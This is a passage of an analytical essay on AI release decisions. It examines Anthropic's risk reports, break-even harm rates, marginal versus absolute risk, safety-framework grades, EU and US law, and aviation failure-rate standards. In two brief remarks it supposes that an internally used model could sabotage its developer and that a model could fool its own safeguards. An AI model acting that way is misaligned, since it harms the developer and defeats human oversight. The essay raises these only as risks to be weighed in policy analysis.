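Anthropic ended its February report by weighing risks against benefits. It concluded that its continued development and release of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and its position allowed it to do useful things, including putting extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, working out safety practices that are practical for competitors to copy, and telling governments what AI can do. In a footnote, it says that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and otherwise reasons informally.

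This comes closer to a Bayes rule than anything else in the report. But the benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading developer, not from any one model. A company that withholds one model for three months loses at most part of its influence over governments. The loss used in deciding whether to withhold the model should therefore include only the benefits that the delay would forfeit.

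Counting too much damage to the developer's own position can reverse a decision. Suppose the developer in the worked case raises the loss from withholding from 1 to 2 to allow for this damage. The break-even harm rate doubles to 1 in 500, and the developer now withholds the system only if the probability that it is bad is above 47%, up from 21%. A developer who began with even odds and saw one failure in 1,000 tests would put that probability at 31%, so it would have withheld the system before the change but would release it now, with no new evidence about the system.

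Anthropic expects its section on benefits to become "more load-bearing" if risks rise, so the size of the benefits will matter more. It also acknowledges that by building powerful models it may help competitors build them sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. It calls this effect difficult to analyse and treats it as a caveat to the low ratings.

The company making these estimates has a large financial stake in the answer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement organised by the Center about the company's risk-taking. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to want someone else to check its estimates of the losses as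 well as the probabilities, though it doesn't make those estimates wrong.

A developer can withhold a model from release and still use it internally. The August report describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release, but its staff use it heavily for coding and other work. In the worked case, withholding has the same loss at every harm rate only because nobody uses a withheld system. If a model could sabotage the company that built it, much of that danger remains when the company keeps it for internal use.

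### Marginal risk

Anthropic gives each danger two ratings. Marginal risk is the danger its models add to that from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the danger the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

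Thinking in terms of marginal risk changes the assumed loss from withholding. Suppose that 80% of users would switch to a rival system if the developer in the worked case withheld its own, and the other 20% would go without. If the rival's harm rate is 0.002, withholding has a loss of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8,

and the break-even harm rate rises from 0.001 to 0.0018. The same reasoning can also make a developer stricter. If the rival's harm rate is only 0.0005, the loss from withholding falls to 0.6, and the developer should release only if its own system has a harm rate below 0.0006.

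The argument works for a single developer who knows the rival's harm rate. But suppose two developers each have a harm rate of 0.0015, and each thinks the other's is 0.002. Both compare a loss of 1.5 from releasing with 1.8 from withholding, and both release. If both had withheld, the loss would have been 1. Each developer only had to think it was a little safer than its competitor, which is easy to believe. The absolute rating would reveal this mistake because it is based on what happens if every developer behaves the same way, and 1.5 is more than 1. That is a good reason for Anthropic to keep publishing the rating, although the company no longer promises to act on it alone.

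A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, Anthropic pointed out that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release with a "very low" alignment risk, and had no new concerning properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards. Such a comparison is quick and often reasonable, but it carries over any error in the earlier assessment. Small increases can also build up. If each release were 10% more dangerous than the last, too little for most tests to detect, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model the developer first assessed.

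### How clear the policies are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* graded developers' policies against risk-management practice in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would have scored 54%.

The grades measure what companies have written down, not how safe their models are, and Anthropic's grade predates its current policy. The researchers also accept that low scores might be expected in a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are often too vague to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it kept them. In Wald's terms, outsiders can't reconstruct the decision rule, so they can't work out how often a company following it would release a dangerous system.

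### What the law requires

European law lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models must define measurable tiers of risk, explain which tiers they consider acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable by those criteria. The margin serves a similar purpose to an upper confidence bound, but the Code doesn't specify the margin's size or a maximum probability of harm.

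California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. These figures set a minimum severity but no minimum probability. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, so a developer with a lenient threshold can comply by describing it accurately. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it didn't specify how probable the harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable.

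Anthropic meets the European and Californian rules through a separate compliance framework. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin objects that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is how Anthropic uses Model 2.

### A field with a number

American and European aviation regulators require any system failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour.

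Regulators derived the number from accident records. At the time, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that a new design should do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failure in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could each destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

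Nobody could confirm an accident rate of one in a billion per flight hour by flying, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the aircraft's systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it in a given hour is about one in 10 billion. Showing that one of these systems meets its target takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft can fly in a year.

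This works because the parts wear out in familiar ways, the same designs stay in service for decades, and engineers can check that the two systems really are independent. AI developers have few of these advantages. Anthropic assessed or released at least four major models between February and September 2026, so each model's record is out of date by the time the next arrives. A model's safeguards are not clearly independent, since a model or an attacker that can fool one may be able to fool the others. Unlike a hydraulic pump, a model also faces people who want to misuse it and look for new ways to make it fail.

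Even in aviation, regulators don't check software against the limit by estimating how often its errors occur, because they consider such estimates infeasible. Instead, they require more rigorous development and checking for software whose failure would be more serious. So software, the part of an airliner most like an AI system, has no measured failure rate. AI developers can fairly cite this to defend arguing for safety in words rather than numbers, but in aviation an outside authority decides whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough.
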